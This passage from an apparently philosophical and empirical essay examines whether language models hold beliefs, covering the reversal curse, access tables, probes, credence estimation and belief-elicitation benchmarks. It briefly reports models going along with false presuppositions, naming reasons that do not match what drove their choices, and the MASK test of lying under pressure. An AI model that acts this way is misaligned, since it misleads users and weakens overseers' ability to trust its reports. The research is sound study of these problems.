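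Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training text, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text gave the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description. When the text gave the name first, the model gave the right name for none of these prompts, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. The same kind of model could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt.

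A reverse question is a fair test only if the original fact answers it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two items in a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "a poodle is a mammal" does not imply "a mammal is a poodle." The inverse is valid for the mayor of Ardale because the town has exactly one mayor.

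The curse persists in models that learn new facts by ordinary next-token prediction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. With ordinary training, accuracy on the missing direction was near 0%. It rose to 45% on invented facts about celebrities when the researchers hid parts of each sentence and trained a model to restore them. When they never hid the first item, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell back to 0%.

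Even in the successful models, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a probe could not distinguish the step between them from a step to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the models had learned two separate entries rather than one fact they could use in either direction. Their probe could detect only simple linear relationships, so a more complicated link may exist.

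Other remedies have had partial success. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a new recipe for the training data to raise a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% (*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*). Letting a model read text in both directions does not fully solve the problem either, according to research reviewed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

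Large models do much better on real facts (74% for GPT-5), though the 2023 tests used different facts. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the Wikipedia study, calls the reversal curse a recall problem because models recognise reverse answers that they can't produce. But recognition doesn't show that the model has stored the fact in a form it can use in both directions. A multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson's band lists "Love and Money" as an option, so a model can start from that name and check who the bassist was, which is the direction it learned.

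The same explanation would fit the Ardale answers. If the training text mostly had sentences such as "Ruth Venn, the mayor of Ardale, opened the bridge", the model would have learned to get from Venn's name to the office, which is what it needs for the two questions that contain her name. "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" requires it to get from the office to her name, and it might instead produce a name that often followed "the mayor of Ardale" in older text. That would explain the answer "Tom Pell" without assuming that the model weighed the two candidates and chose him.

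### When the question presupposes a falsehood

The question "When did Tom Pell become mayor of Ardale?" presupposes that Pell became mayor rather than asking whether he did. Anyone who answers with a year appears to agree that he did. A loaded question like this can lead the answerer to accept a claim without judging whether it is true.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, compared loaded questions with direct ones, using the positions that four German parties gave on 38 political claims before the 2024 European elections. For each position they wrote a direct question whose correct answer was yes, another whose correct answer was no, and several loaded questions that presupposed the opposite of the party's view. One loaded question asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The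 CDU/CSU does not want this, so a good answer would challenge the question.

GPT-4o accepted the false claim in 41% of its responses to loaded questions and rejected it in 38%. The rest were too vague to classify. A small Mistral model accepted 64% and rejected 10%, while a small Llama model accepted 31%, rejected 21% and was vague in nearly half.

Ignorance explains some of these failures, but not all. The researchers had asked each direct question three times, which gave six answers per fact. When GPT-4o got at most one of the six right, it accepted the false claim all three times for 85% of the loaded questions. When it got all six right, it rejected the claim all three times for only 53% of them.

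Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a human habit of avoiding open disagreement, which spares the other person embarrassment. If so, a model may accept a claim in a loaded question even though it would deny the claim if asked directly. Its acceptance is then poor evidence that it believes the claim. The models tested are from 2024 and two are small, so the rates may be quite different in current systems.

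### How a gap can appear without a difference in belief

The same study shows that a set of yes/no questions can make a model seem to know far more than it does if the right answer is always "yes". Mistral's model answered 80% of the direct questions correctly when the answer was yes, but only 43% when it was no. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 64%.

A bias towards "Yes" can produce the Ardale pattern in a model with no belief about who the mayor is. The model agrees that Venn is the mayor because it agrees with most claims, and it names Pell because the open question requires a name. Asking about a true and a false version of each claim, and giving credit only when the model gets both right, corrects for this bias. A model that always says "Yes" or always says "No" then scores zero.

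Guessing also succeeds more often on yes/no questions than on open ones. A model that picks "Yes" or "No" at random will be right half the time, while a random name is almost never the right answer to an open question. A pass mark only partly solves this. Calderon and colleagues required at least five correct answers out of eight, a standard that a guesser will meet on a yes/no question 36% of the time. With four options instead of two, the figure is below 3%. Requiring the guesser to pass both a true and a false version of a yes/no question lowers the 36% to about 13%.

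Calderon and colleagues also shuffled the four options so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice. A model that always chose the first option would get two out of eight and fail. Repeating the question is less effective at catching a consistent guess. A model may choose "Ruth Venn" all eight times because it sounds like a mayor's name. One way to detect this is to ask about invented towns, which the model can't have learned anything about, and see how often it agrees.

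A question's wording can also provide clues to the answer. In the conversational multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson's band, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. According to the question, he formed the band with three people from Friends Again, so a reader who knows none of these bands can still rule out one option. Such clues can make recognition look better than recall even when the model has only vague knowledge of the fact. The researchers chose wrong options of the same type and theme as the right one, which reduces the problem, but clues like this one remain. For a yes/no question, the equivalent control is to put an equally plausible wrong name in the same sentence.

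Rewording a question can change the answer even when the form of the question stays the same. When Rodriguez and colleagues reworded their paired prompts about categories, one new version lowered Gemma-2-2B's correlation from 0.76 to 0.54. A difference between the answers to a single yes/no question and a single open one may therefore come partly from the particular words used. Asking each form in several wordings helps separate the effect of form from the effect of wording.

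Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. The results are compatible, because those tests compared overall success rates. If a new wording makes a model lose some facts and gain as many others, its success rate stays the same although many individual answers have changed. A stable average is therefore not enough to support a claim about what a model believes on one matter, such as who is the mayor of Ardale. Most of the models Calderon and colleagues tested were also much larger than Gemma-2-2B.

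Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted it until it adopted a specific false answer. When they asked again with the whole conversation still in the prompt, a small Llama model was right in 16 of 46 cases. It was right in 42, with the same weights, when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in this test were not statistically reliable. Asking every question in a new conversation, as in the Ardale example, removes this source of disagreement.

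That example still lacks the other controls. A researcher could add them by asking, in several wordings, whether Ruth Venn is the mayor, whether Tom Pell is, and whether someone with an invented name is. If the model says "Yes" to all three, its answer about Venn is no evidence of belief. If it says "Yes" only to Venn and Pell, it associates both with the office but may have no belief about which of them holds it now. If it says "Yes" only to Venn but still answers "Tom Pell" to every wording of the open question, bias and guessing are poor explanations. The model would then have information about Venn that it can use when a question contains her name but not when the question gives only the office. An access table would list these as two separate entries.

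## Belief relative to the question asked

Elga and Rayo devised access tables to describe people who can use a piece of information on some occasions but not on others. They argue that to explain what someone does, we have to specify both what information she has and the circumstances in which she can access it.

Elga and Rayo's first example is the reverse phone book, which lists entries by number instead of by name. Computer hackers prized these books in the early 1980s because a hacker who wanted to trick the person at a certain number could look up their name and use it to gain their confidence. An ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but finding one number in it could mean reading hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo call information accessible if it is immediately available, so the two books make the same information accessible for different purposes.

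Human memory has similar limits. Jack rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't produce a name. He could therefore redirect a letter addressed to her but not greet her by name through her door.

A word puzzle shows the same thing. When asked whether any English word ends in "mt", many people give up, although they have known for years how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo think that someone who solves the puzzle gains access, for a new purpose, to information she already had. They acknowledge that others would say she also learns something new.

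An access table lists the information a subject can use in each elicitation condition, which Elga and Rayo define as a choice situation for that subject. An abridged table for Jack has two rows:

| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Given a name and asked for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Given an apartment and asked for the name | Nothing relevant |

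The information in a row may be false. To predict what Jack will do, we also need to know what he wants, for example, to give the right answer. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) sets out the probabilistic version of the theory, in which each row contains a credence function. The rational choice in a given condition is the option with the highest expected utility according to that row's function.

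Conditions can differ in how the subject responds as well as in the question. A patient known as D.F., whose brain damage affected her sight, could post a card through a slanted slot without error but did very badly when asked to describe or demonstrate the slot's angle. Her table needs separate rows for posting a card and reporting an angle.

### Can a theory of belief do without such conditions?

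Suppose we want to describe Jack's mental state in a way that settles which of these blanks he can fill:

The person in apartment ___ is named "Beatrice Ogden".

The person in apartment 23-H is named "___".

Jack can fill only the blank for the apartment, even though both sentences, once complete, express the same proposition. This conflicts with the simplest proposal, that someone who believes a proposition can fill any blank in a sentence that expresses it. On that proposal, Jack should be able to fill both blanks if he believes the proposition and neither if he doesn't.

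One alternative is that Jack believes the proposition under one "mode of presentation", or way of thinking about it, but not under another. Another is that he has a belief about the correct answer to one of the questions but not to the other. Elga and Rayo reply that both suggestions only move the relativity from the believing to what is believed. In the second suggestion, each belief has a particular question built into it.

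Alternatively, Jack might have no belief until somebody says "Beatrice Ogden", when he immediately forms one. Audi's distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one suggests this view. Elga and Rayo ask what in Jack's earlier state explains his quick answer. If nothing does, the theory leaves his memories out of its account of his mind. If he had a memory that became a belief when he recalled it, the theory has to specify which memories he can recall in which conditions, which gives it the same structure as an access table.

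Attributing contradictory beliefs doesn't avoid the problem either. A witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of lineups, but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. We could say she believes the culprit had a beard and also believes he didn't. The same description would fit a second witness who picks beardless men and helps draw bearded ones, so it leaves out how the two differ. Calling the first witness uncertain is no better, because she doesn't hesitate in either situation.

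Elga and Rayo reach their conclusion by going through the alternatives they can think of, so they haven't proved that no alternative could work. They claim only that it is hard to see how a theory could avoid some relativity to conditions.

### Why access in one condition is not enough for belief

One natural rule for getting from a table to a belief is that someone believes a proposition if she can access it in at least one condition. David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, and Robert Stalnaker relied on one for belief, but Elga and Rayo reject the rule.

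Their reason comes from a crossword example. A solver who knows how to spell "dreamt" sees four blanks followed by "MT" and can't think of a word. Her row for this condition has to assign some probability to the proposition that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling. That probability must be low, perhaps 0.1, to explain why she leaves the blanks empty. But then the negation has a probability of 0.9, so the one-row rule would imply that she is confident "dreamt" is not spelled that way, when the word just hasn't occurred to her.

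Elga and Rayo replace the rule with a looser test from Schwitzgebel's work. An ordinary belief goes with a cluster of dispositions to act and react in ways people regard as typical of it. We should attribute the belief to someone if we can predict enough of that cluster from her access table. The crossword solver passes, since she spells "dreamt" correctly in letters and agrees at once that it ends in "mt". They call the test a useful heuristic because they think the relation between tables and beliefs is too messy for any simple principle. They don't specify how many dispositions are enough.

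### Fragmented minds and question-relative beliefs

Access tables develop an older idea of Lewis and Stalnaker. Lewis reported in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He proposed that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. Stalnaker likewise held that someone can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what she does in some kinds of situation. Both treated a fragment as a set of possible worlds, so each fragment includes everything its contents entail.

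A full description of a believer needs more than a list of fragments. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, points out that the same list would fit someone who used Lewis's railway map on the street and his street map on the train. Specifying when each fragment is in use may not be enough either, because different fragments may guide different activities at the same time. In a case Egan adapts from Stalnaker, a man plays shrewd chess while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people playing next to him. One body of information guides his moves while another guides what he says. An access table can represent this by giving the two activities separate rows.

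Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek connect access more closely to belief. They say that people believe propositions only as answers to questions. Like Groenendijk and Stokhof, they model questions as partitions of the possibilities. Stalnaker had considered a theory of this kind and dropped it. He thought it might suit people who staff information booths, but didn't see how it could explain action in general. That worry has less force for a language model that only answers questions.

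Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, responds with a rule about which question a choice raises:

A choice raises question Q if and only if each option has the same payoff in any two possibilities that are in the same cell of Q.

When Tom writes "dreamt" in a letter, his success depends on how the word is spelled, so his choice raises the question "How do you spell 'dreamt'?" When he tries to solve the riddle about "mt", his success depends on which words end in those letters, which is a different question. On Hoek's theory, a belief guides only choices that raise the question it answers, so Tom can spell the word and still fail the riddle. Hoek finds support in the way people talk. "Tom knows that 'dreamt' ends in -mt" sounds true with the stress on "-mt", but stressing "dreamt" suggests that he could have solved the riddle.

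### A correct "yes" and a failed open question

Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who is asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know. Yet if someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." A single credence can't explain both reactions, because one high enough to explain the confident "yes" would make the hesitation puzzling.

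Lewis and Stalnaker would say that one of Lucille's fragments contains the information about Gretl and another lacks it. By the one-row rule, she believes that the name was Gretl. Elga and Rayo would describe her responses with two rows and ask whether the whole table predicts enough of the typical dispositions. Neither account predicts which of the two questions she would fail. Both could describe her just as easily if she had named Gretl unprompted and then denied it when asked directly.

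Question-relative theories explain why the open question is harder. "Was her name Gretl?" has two possible answers, while "What was her name?" has one for every possible name. Someone can have an answer to the yes-or-no question without having any view on the open one. Hoek adds that a belief about a larger question brings with it beliefs about its parts, the smaller questions it entails. On this theory, anyone who believes that the answer to the open question is Gretl must also believe that the answer to the yes-or-no question is yes.

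Hoek also holds that if someone has any view on a larger question, even a partial one, it combines with her beliefs about the parts. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions*, object to this rule using one of Hoek's own examples. Juliet sees a smudged phone number ending in 6300 and recognises it as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. Her dialling suggests that she has a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?" Under Hoek's rule, this combines with her belief that the number ends in 6300 to give her the whole number, so she should be able to finish dialling. Hoek says that the question in the booth is only about the last four digits, on which Juliet has no view. Kipper and colleagues reject that description, and whether her call reaches Romeo does depend on the other digits too. The same difficulty arises for Lucille. If she is sure that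 the youngest child wasn't called Maria, she has a partial view on the open question, and Hoek's rule implies that she can answer it.

The Ardale model is a harder case, because it gives a wrong name where Lucille gives none. Suppose all its answers express beliefs of a single believer. If it believes that Tom Pell is the answer to "Who is the mayor?", Hoek's theory implies that its answer to "Is Ruth Venn the mayor?" is no, since the second question is part of the first. But the model answers "Yes", and the theory doesn't allow that combination. It does allow inconsistent beliefs when neither question is part of the other. For example, a student might believe that Michigan had 120 murders last year and that Detroit, which is in Michigan, had more than 200. A defender of the theory would have to say that at least one of the Ardale model's answers doesn't express a belief, or agree with Chalmers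 that each conversation involves a different entity. Yalcin's version doesn't require answers to carry over from a larger question to its parts, so the model can hold both beliefs, as it can if they are in separate fragments or in separate rows of an access table.

Someone may be able to answer a question in one circumstance but not in another. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal imagine a man called Chip who can pick out his bank card's security code in a multiple-choice test that includes "none of the above" but can't write it in a blank. He might also remember it when calm and forget it under stress. The question is the same in each pair of cases, so a partition can't explain the difference. An access table can have a row for each circumstance, so it better suits results like those of Calderon and colleagues, whose models often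 recognised answers they couldn't recall.

### Does a table explain anything?

This flexibility leads to the main objection to access tables. If each row covers a single narrow situation, a table can fit any behaviour and becomes a list of what the subject does. Elga and Rayo raise the problem themselves and credit it to Aaron Norby, to Hoek, and to Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby gives the example of a man named Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's. Someone who believes in fragments will say that Magellan acts as if the streets are parallel when the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby argues that if "active" means the fragment is guiding his behaviour, the explanation is empty, because it means only that he acts as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act that way. Psychologists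 could find out independently which conditions bring a memory to mind. For example, the letters "Sal" might help someone remember the capital of Oregon. But Norby thinks those conditions would then explain the behaviour without any need for fragments.

Elga and Rayo reply that a good table has to balance two requirements. Its conditions should be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe that behaviour systematically. Egan asks for further constraints in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), because some pairing of information with situations will always match what a subject does. One option, which Egan attributes to Bendaña and Mandelbaum in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, is to require that fragments correspond to how the subject actually stores information.

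Researchers can test whether a table for a language model is more than a list of answers by drawing up its rows from one set of prompts and using them to predict answers to prompts they haven't tried. This requires rows that cover more than one exact wording, such as a row for all questions containing Ruth Venn's name. Norby could still say that the presence of the name fully explains the answers. That seems right about what causes them, but the table also specifies what information the model has when it sees the name, and the model's answers to new questions depend on that information.

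Norby also argues that fragments make belief too easy to have. Suppose someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. He acts as if the tooth is gold without believing it. A language model that goes along with a loaded question may be doing something similar. This is a serious problem for the one-row rule but a much smaller one for Elga and Rayo's looser test, because going along with a remark in one conversation involves few of the dispositions that people expect of a believer.

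Hoek objects that if the conditions under which a belief guides action have nothing to do with its content, beliefs become too erratic to explain ordinary conduct. Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy. If that belief might guide her only on special occasions, it is no longer clear why she eats them daily. Elga and Rayo can answer that this information would appear in almost every row of Mary's table, and that most beliefs are like hers. But they offer no general reason to expect this, whereas Hoek's theory explains it by the fact that Mary's choice raises the same question each day.

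### Too much knowledge in a single row

Philosophers divided the mind into fragments partly to avoid logical omniscience. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the problem returns within each fragment. Suppose one row of someone's table includes a few premises and the rule that if "A" and "If A, then B" are both true, so is "B". A single row is closed under entailment, as Hintikka's model is, so in that condition she knows every conclusion the rule can reach, however long the proof.

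One reply is that the premises and the rule are never in the same row. Bjerring and Tang answer that a mind so finely divided could miss even the simplest inference, and that nothing in psychology suggests people are like this. Elga and Rayo instead rely on salience, roughly what the subject is attending to. Someone attending to "it is windy and rainy" as a unit need not be attending to "it is rainy", so her credences in that condition don't have to respect the step from one to the other. Bjerring and Tang respond that some conclusions are built entirely from sentences that are already salient. A person can infer "S and T" from S and T, and then infer "T and (S and T)". It is hard to see why she would attend to every part of the longer sentence but not to the sentence itself.

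Language models raise this problem in practice. The models in *ImplicitHop* usually couldn't name a point two links away in a network, even though the prompt listed every link. If the row for two-link questions contained every link, it would also contain the answer. To fit the results, the row has to leave out some links that the same model could use when asked about them directly. This description is consistent, but a table with many such rows is close to the list of test results that Norby objects to.

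Hoek's theory has a similar defect. If Chip's security code is 107, then every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so the theory implies that Chip can't know his code without also believing that it is prime. Kipper and colleagues propose that Chip believes something if, in the circumstances normal for that belief, he is disposed to use a procedure that leads him to act on it in the time available. A procedure for remembering a code needn't test whether it is prime. A drawback of this theory is that it requires a set of normal circumstances for every belief.

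### An access table for Ardale

The three answers in the Ardale example give this table, with a fourth row for a question that nobody has asked:

| Elicitation condition | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| Asked who the mayor of Ardale is | Tom Pell is the mayor |
| Asked whether Ruth Venn is the mayor | Ruth Venn is the mayor |
| Asked what office Ruth Venn holds | Ruth Venn is the mayor |
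| Asked whether Tom Pell is the mayor | Not yet known |

The entries depend on an assumption about the model's goal. Elga and Rayo use tables to predict behaviour only for agents that use their information to further their goals. If the model's goal is to answer correctly, its "Yes" is a sign that it has information about Venn. If the "Yes" comes only from a bias towards agreeing, the second row should be empty.

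By the one-row rule, the model believes both that Venn is the mayor and that Pell is. Elga and Rayo's looser test has no clear result, because the model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that Venn is the mayor but lacks one of the most typical, naming her when asked who the mayor is. Counting rows doesn't help either. Two rows support Venn and one supports Pell, but merging the two, which both mention Venn's name, would make the count equal without changing the model.

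### Whether "read by a probe" can be a row

The researcher's probe also scored the sentence "Ruth Venn is the mayor of Ardale" as true. With a row for this result, one table would cover both the model's answers and its internal states.

The phone book example offers some support for such a row. Elga and Rayo describe the book's information as accessible for some purposes and not for others, even though a book has no purposes. If a hacker can have access to the information in a book, a researcher with a probe can have access to the information in a model's activations. D.F. also showed that information can be available through one kind of response and not another, and a probe might count as one more kind of response. Elga and Rayo say that their tables are neutral about the mechanism that makes information available, so the unusual route from activations to a score should not rule out the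 row.

An elicitation condition in an agent's table is a situation in which that agent has a choice to make. When a researcher applies a probe, the model has no choice to make that depends on the result. It processes the sentence exactly as it would without the probe, and a separate program turns its activations into a score. The probe's success therefore belongs in the researcher's table, just as the hacker's success with a reverse phone book belongs in the hacker's. D.F. is different because she used the angle of the slot herself, to post the card. If a brain scan had revealed the angle to her doctor, the doctor would have gained the information, but D.F. would have been no better at describing the slot.

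Two further points count against the row. First, Norby notes that psychologists distinguish activating knowledge from using it, since people can activate knowledge and still not use it in what they do next. A signal in the activations may likewise go unused. Second, Elga and Rayo count information as accessible only if it is immediately available. An ordinary phone book contains everything the hacker wants, but finding it takes a page-by-page search. If a probe has to do a lot of computation of its own, its success may be more like the result of that search.

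The definition therefore rules out the row, but the probe may still help to explain the rows the table does have. Elga and Rayo challenged their opponents to say what about Jack's state before the question explained his quick answer. A table can't fully explain this either, since it describes what Jack can do but not what makes him able to do it. Elga and Rayo consider such questions important but leave them to others. For a language model, a probe is one way to start answering them.

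A probe's reading could also lead to a genuine entry. If the model uses the same signal to answer a question, the information belongs in the row for that question. Showing this would require changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes. Developers could also give the model the probe's score so that it can withhold an answer the probe marks as false. The information would then be available to the model and the probe together, much as it is to a hacker who owns the right book.

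In the Ardale example, the researcher took the reading from a sentence that contained Ruth Venn's name, so it bears mainly on the two rows that already list her as mayor. A reading taken while the model is answering "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" would be more informative. If a probe detected Venn at that point and the model still answered "Tom Pell", the first row would stay as it is, and the model would contain information about Venn that it wasn't using to answer.

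## Inferring a degree of belief from many answers

The access table for Ardale lists the information the model can use for each question, but it doesn't show how confident the model is.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common methods of estimating a model's credence, or degree of belief. One is to ask the model for a percentage. Another is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, it gets a credence of about 0.95. The third uses the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "True" and "False". Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they warn that these methods may not measure them accurately.

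### A credence from "yes" and "no"

*Are language models rational?* proposes a formula based on output probabilities. The simplest idea is to equate the model's credence in p with the probability that it answers "Yes" to "Is it the case that p?" That figure is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "Yeah" or "Indeed", so the formula adds up all the ways of assenting. The total can still be too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as a statement that an AI can't discuss the matter. The final version therefore compares assent only with dissent:

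cr(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Researchers can approximate this by considering only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Suppose the Ardale model, asked whether Ruth Venn is the mayor, gives "yes" a probability of 0.63 and "no" a probability of 0.07. Its credence that she is the mayor is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9.

This calculation leaves out the remaining probability of 0.30. The full formula would give 0.93 if all of that went to other ways of agreeing, 0.63 if it went to other ways of disagreeing, and still 0.9 if it went to refusals. A model that evaded the question 99% of the time would also get 0.9 if it said "yes" with a probability of 0.009 and "no" with a probability of 0.001. The proposal also leaves out remarks such as "It is doubtful", so that researchers can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. A model that often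 expresses doubt can therefore have the same credence as one that never does.

The formula also ignores the model's answers to every other question. Suppose it assigns the model a credence of 0.75 that Tom Pell is the mayor. Pell and Venn can't both be mayor, yet this credence and the 0.9 for Venn add up to 1.65. *Are language models rational?* allows for such results because it treats coherence as something a rational believer should achieve, not as a condition for having credences. But on this view, a model that says "yes" to almost everything has a high credence in almost everything. Researchers have to look at the model's other responses to find out whether the 0.9 describes more than its response to one question.

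### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a degree of belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They infer it from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three tasks. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a named player was one. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

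Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the proposition was, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One gave no rule for deciding. The other 12 presented each of four decisions in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as a bet, and as a statement of how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.

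For each case, the researchers estimated a number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assumed that z affects a yes/no decision j as follows:

logit P(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The number αⱼ describes how readily the model acts in response to prompt j, and βⱼ describes how sharply its choice depends on z. Since βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes action more likely. The researchers also assumed that the probabilities a model states vary around z itself. They estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

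The predictions were good for the most capable models. When a model's answers to a prompt differed between two cases, the predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, and generally improved as models scored higher on a general index of capability.

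Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder by predicting decisions where the presentation, the task, or both had not been used in the estimation. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60–80% of the variation, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

A single question may be enough to measure a strong model's belief. Its stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined. In weaker models, the stated probability was a poorer guide. These models also tended to require a higher z before acting when the decision was framed as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. Their decisions still tracked z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that they too have degrees of belief but don't reliably convert them into the probabilities in the instructions.

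The study has a limitation that matters for Ardale. Every prompt stated the proposition to be judged, and none was an open question such as "Which player is a werewolf?" A model might therefore have done very well if it could assess a named player, even if it would name somebody else when asked an open question. Adding open questions would show whether the same z also predicts those answers.

The researchers also dropped any case where any of the 16 answers was in the wrong format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its results describe only the cases where it followed instructions well.

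### Why successful prediction points to one state

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.15. If it follows instructions exactly, it will recommend screening when the threshold it is told to use is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 20% or 33.3%. It will accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, because the expected gain is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points. It will refuse if the prize is only 4 points, because the expected loss is 0.25 points.

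One number thus determines all 12 decisions that come with a rule. Twelve yes/no decisions can turn out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, but only five of these are consistent with a single degree of belief and perfect obedience to the instructions. If each answer came from a separate habit, we would have no reason to expect a model's answers to stay close to those five.

The requirement that a higher z always makes action more likely is essential because a single number can encode any pattern of answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough. Without such restrictions, success would mean little. Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions of their model, one with two hidden numbers per case and another with more flexible curves. Neither predicted noticeably better. If the AI models had used one estimate to state probabilities and another to make decisions, a second number should have helped.

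Another check compares the model's decisions with whether the patients are actually ill. If z captures everything the model has worked out about a patient, then among patients with the same z, those the model decides to screen should be no more likely to be ill than the others. For highly capable models, the average relative departure from this standard was below 5%.

A state that a model's answers share in one conversation need not persist into the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per task, and then sampled five probability estimates from each line. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. Answers from one line still helped to predict answers from another, but usually less well than answers from the same line did.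 A degree of belief inferred from many separate conversations is therefore something like an average, and the model may be more or less confident than that in any one of them.

### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

A model may also choose consistently but misreport what its choices depend on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, neither of which was better on every attribute, and to name the attribute that mattered most. For example, a model had to pick which of two drugs would do more for patients over five years, given low, medium or high ratings for each drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

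From a model's choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

Here d_f is the difference between options A and B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. They used the weights to predict the model's choices on 100 new problems. Across three subjects and four models, each tested with and without thinking, 80.4% of the predictions were correct. A rule that weighted all attributes equally did clearly worse. But the attribute the model named contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

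In some of these mismatches, the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The model named a different attribute from the one identified by its weights 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where these contributions were most similar, but only 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

To find out which attribute mattered more when the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn from 314 such problems. Removing the one identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named. Still, the models' reports were not arbitrary. When they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

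Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief", drawing on Schwitzgebel's view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour. They claim only a weak form of it, limited to this kind of decision. Even that claim may be too strong, because a large weight on safety could reflect either a belief that safety improves patients' outcomes or just a tendency to favour safe options.

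These results are compatible with the finding that strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, because a stated probability is about the patient, while a stated reason is about what caused the model's choice. A model's reports could be good evidence of what it believes about patients even if they are poor evidence of how it decides.

### Eliciting a belief before testing for a lie

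In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a 1,500-example test for lying. Each example has a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model an incentive to say something false about it. In most examples, they also ask the model about the proposition in a neutral setting. If the two answers conflict, they count the answer given under pressure as a lie, whether or not the neutral answer is true.

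The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model identifies which answer, if any, each reply commits to. If the replies are inconsistent or show that the tested model doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the case as a lie.

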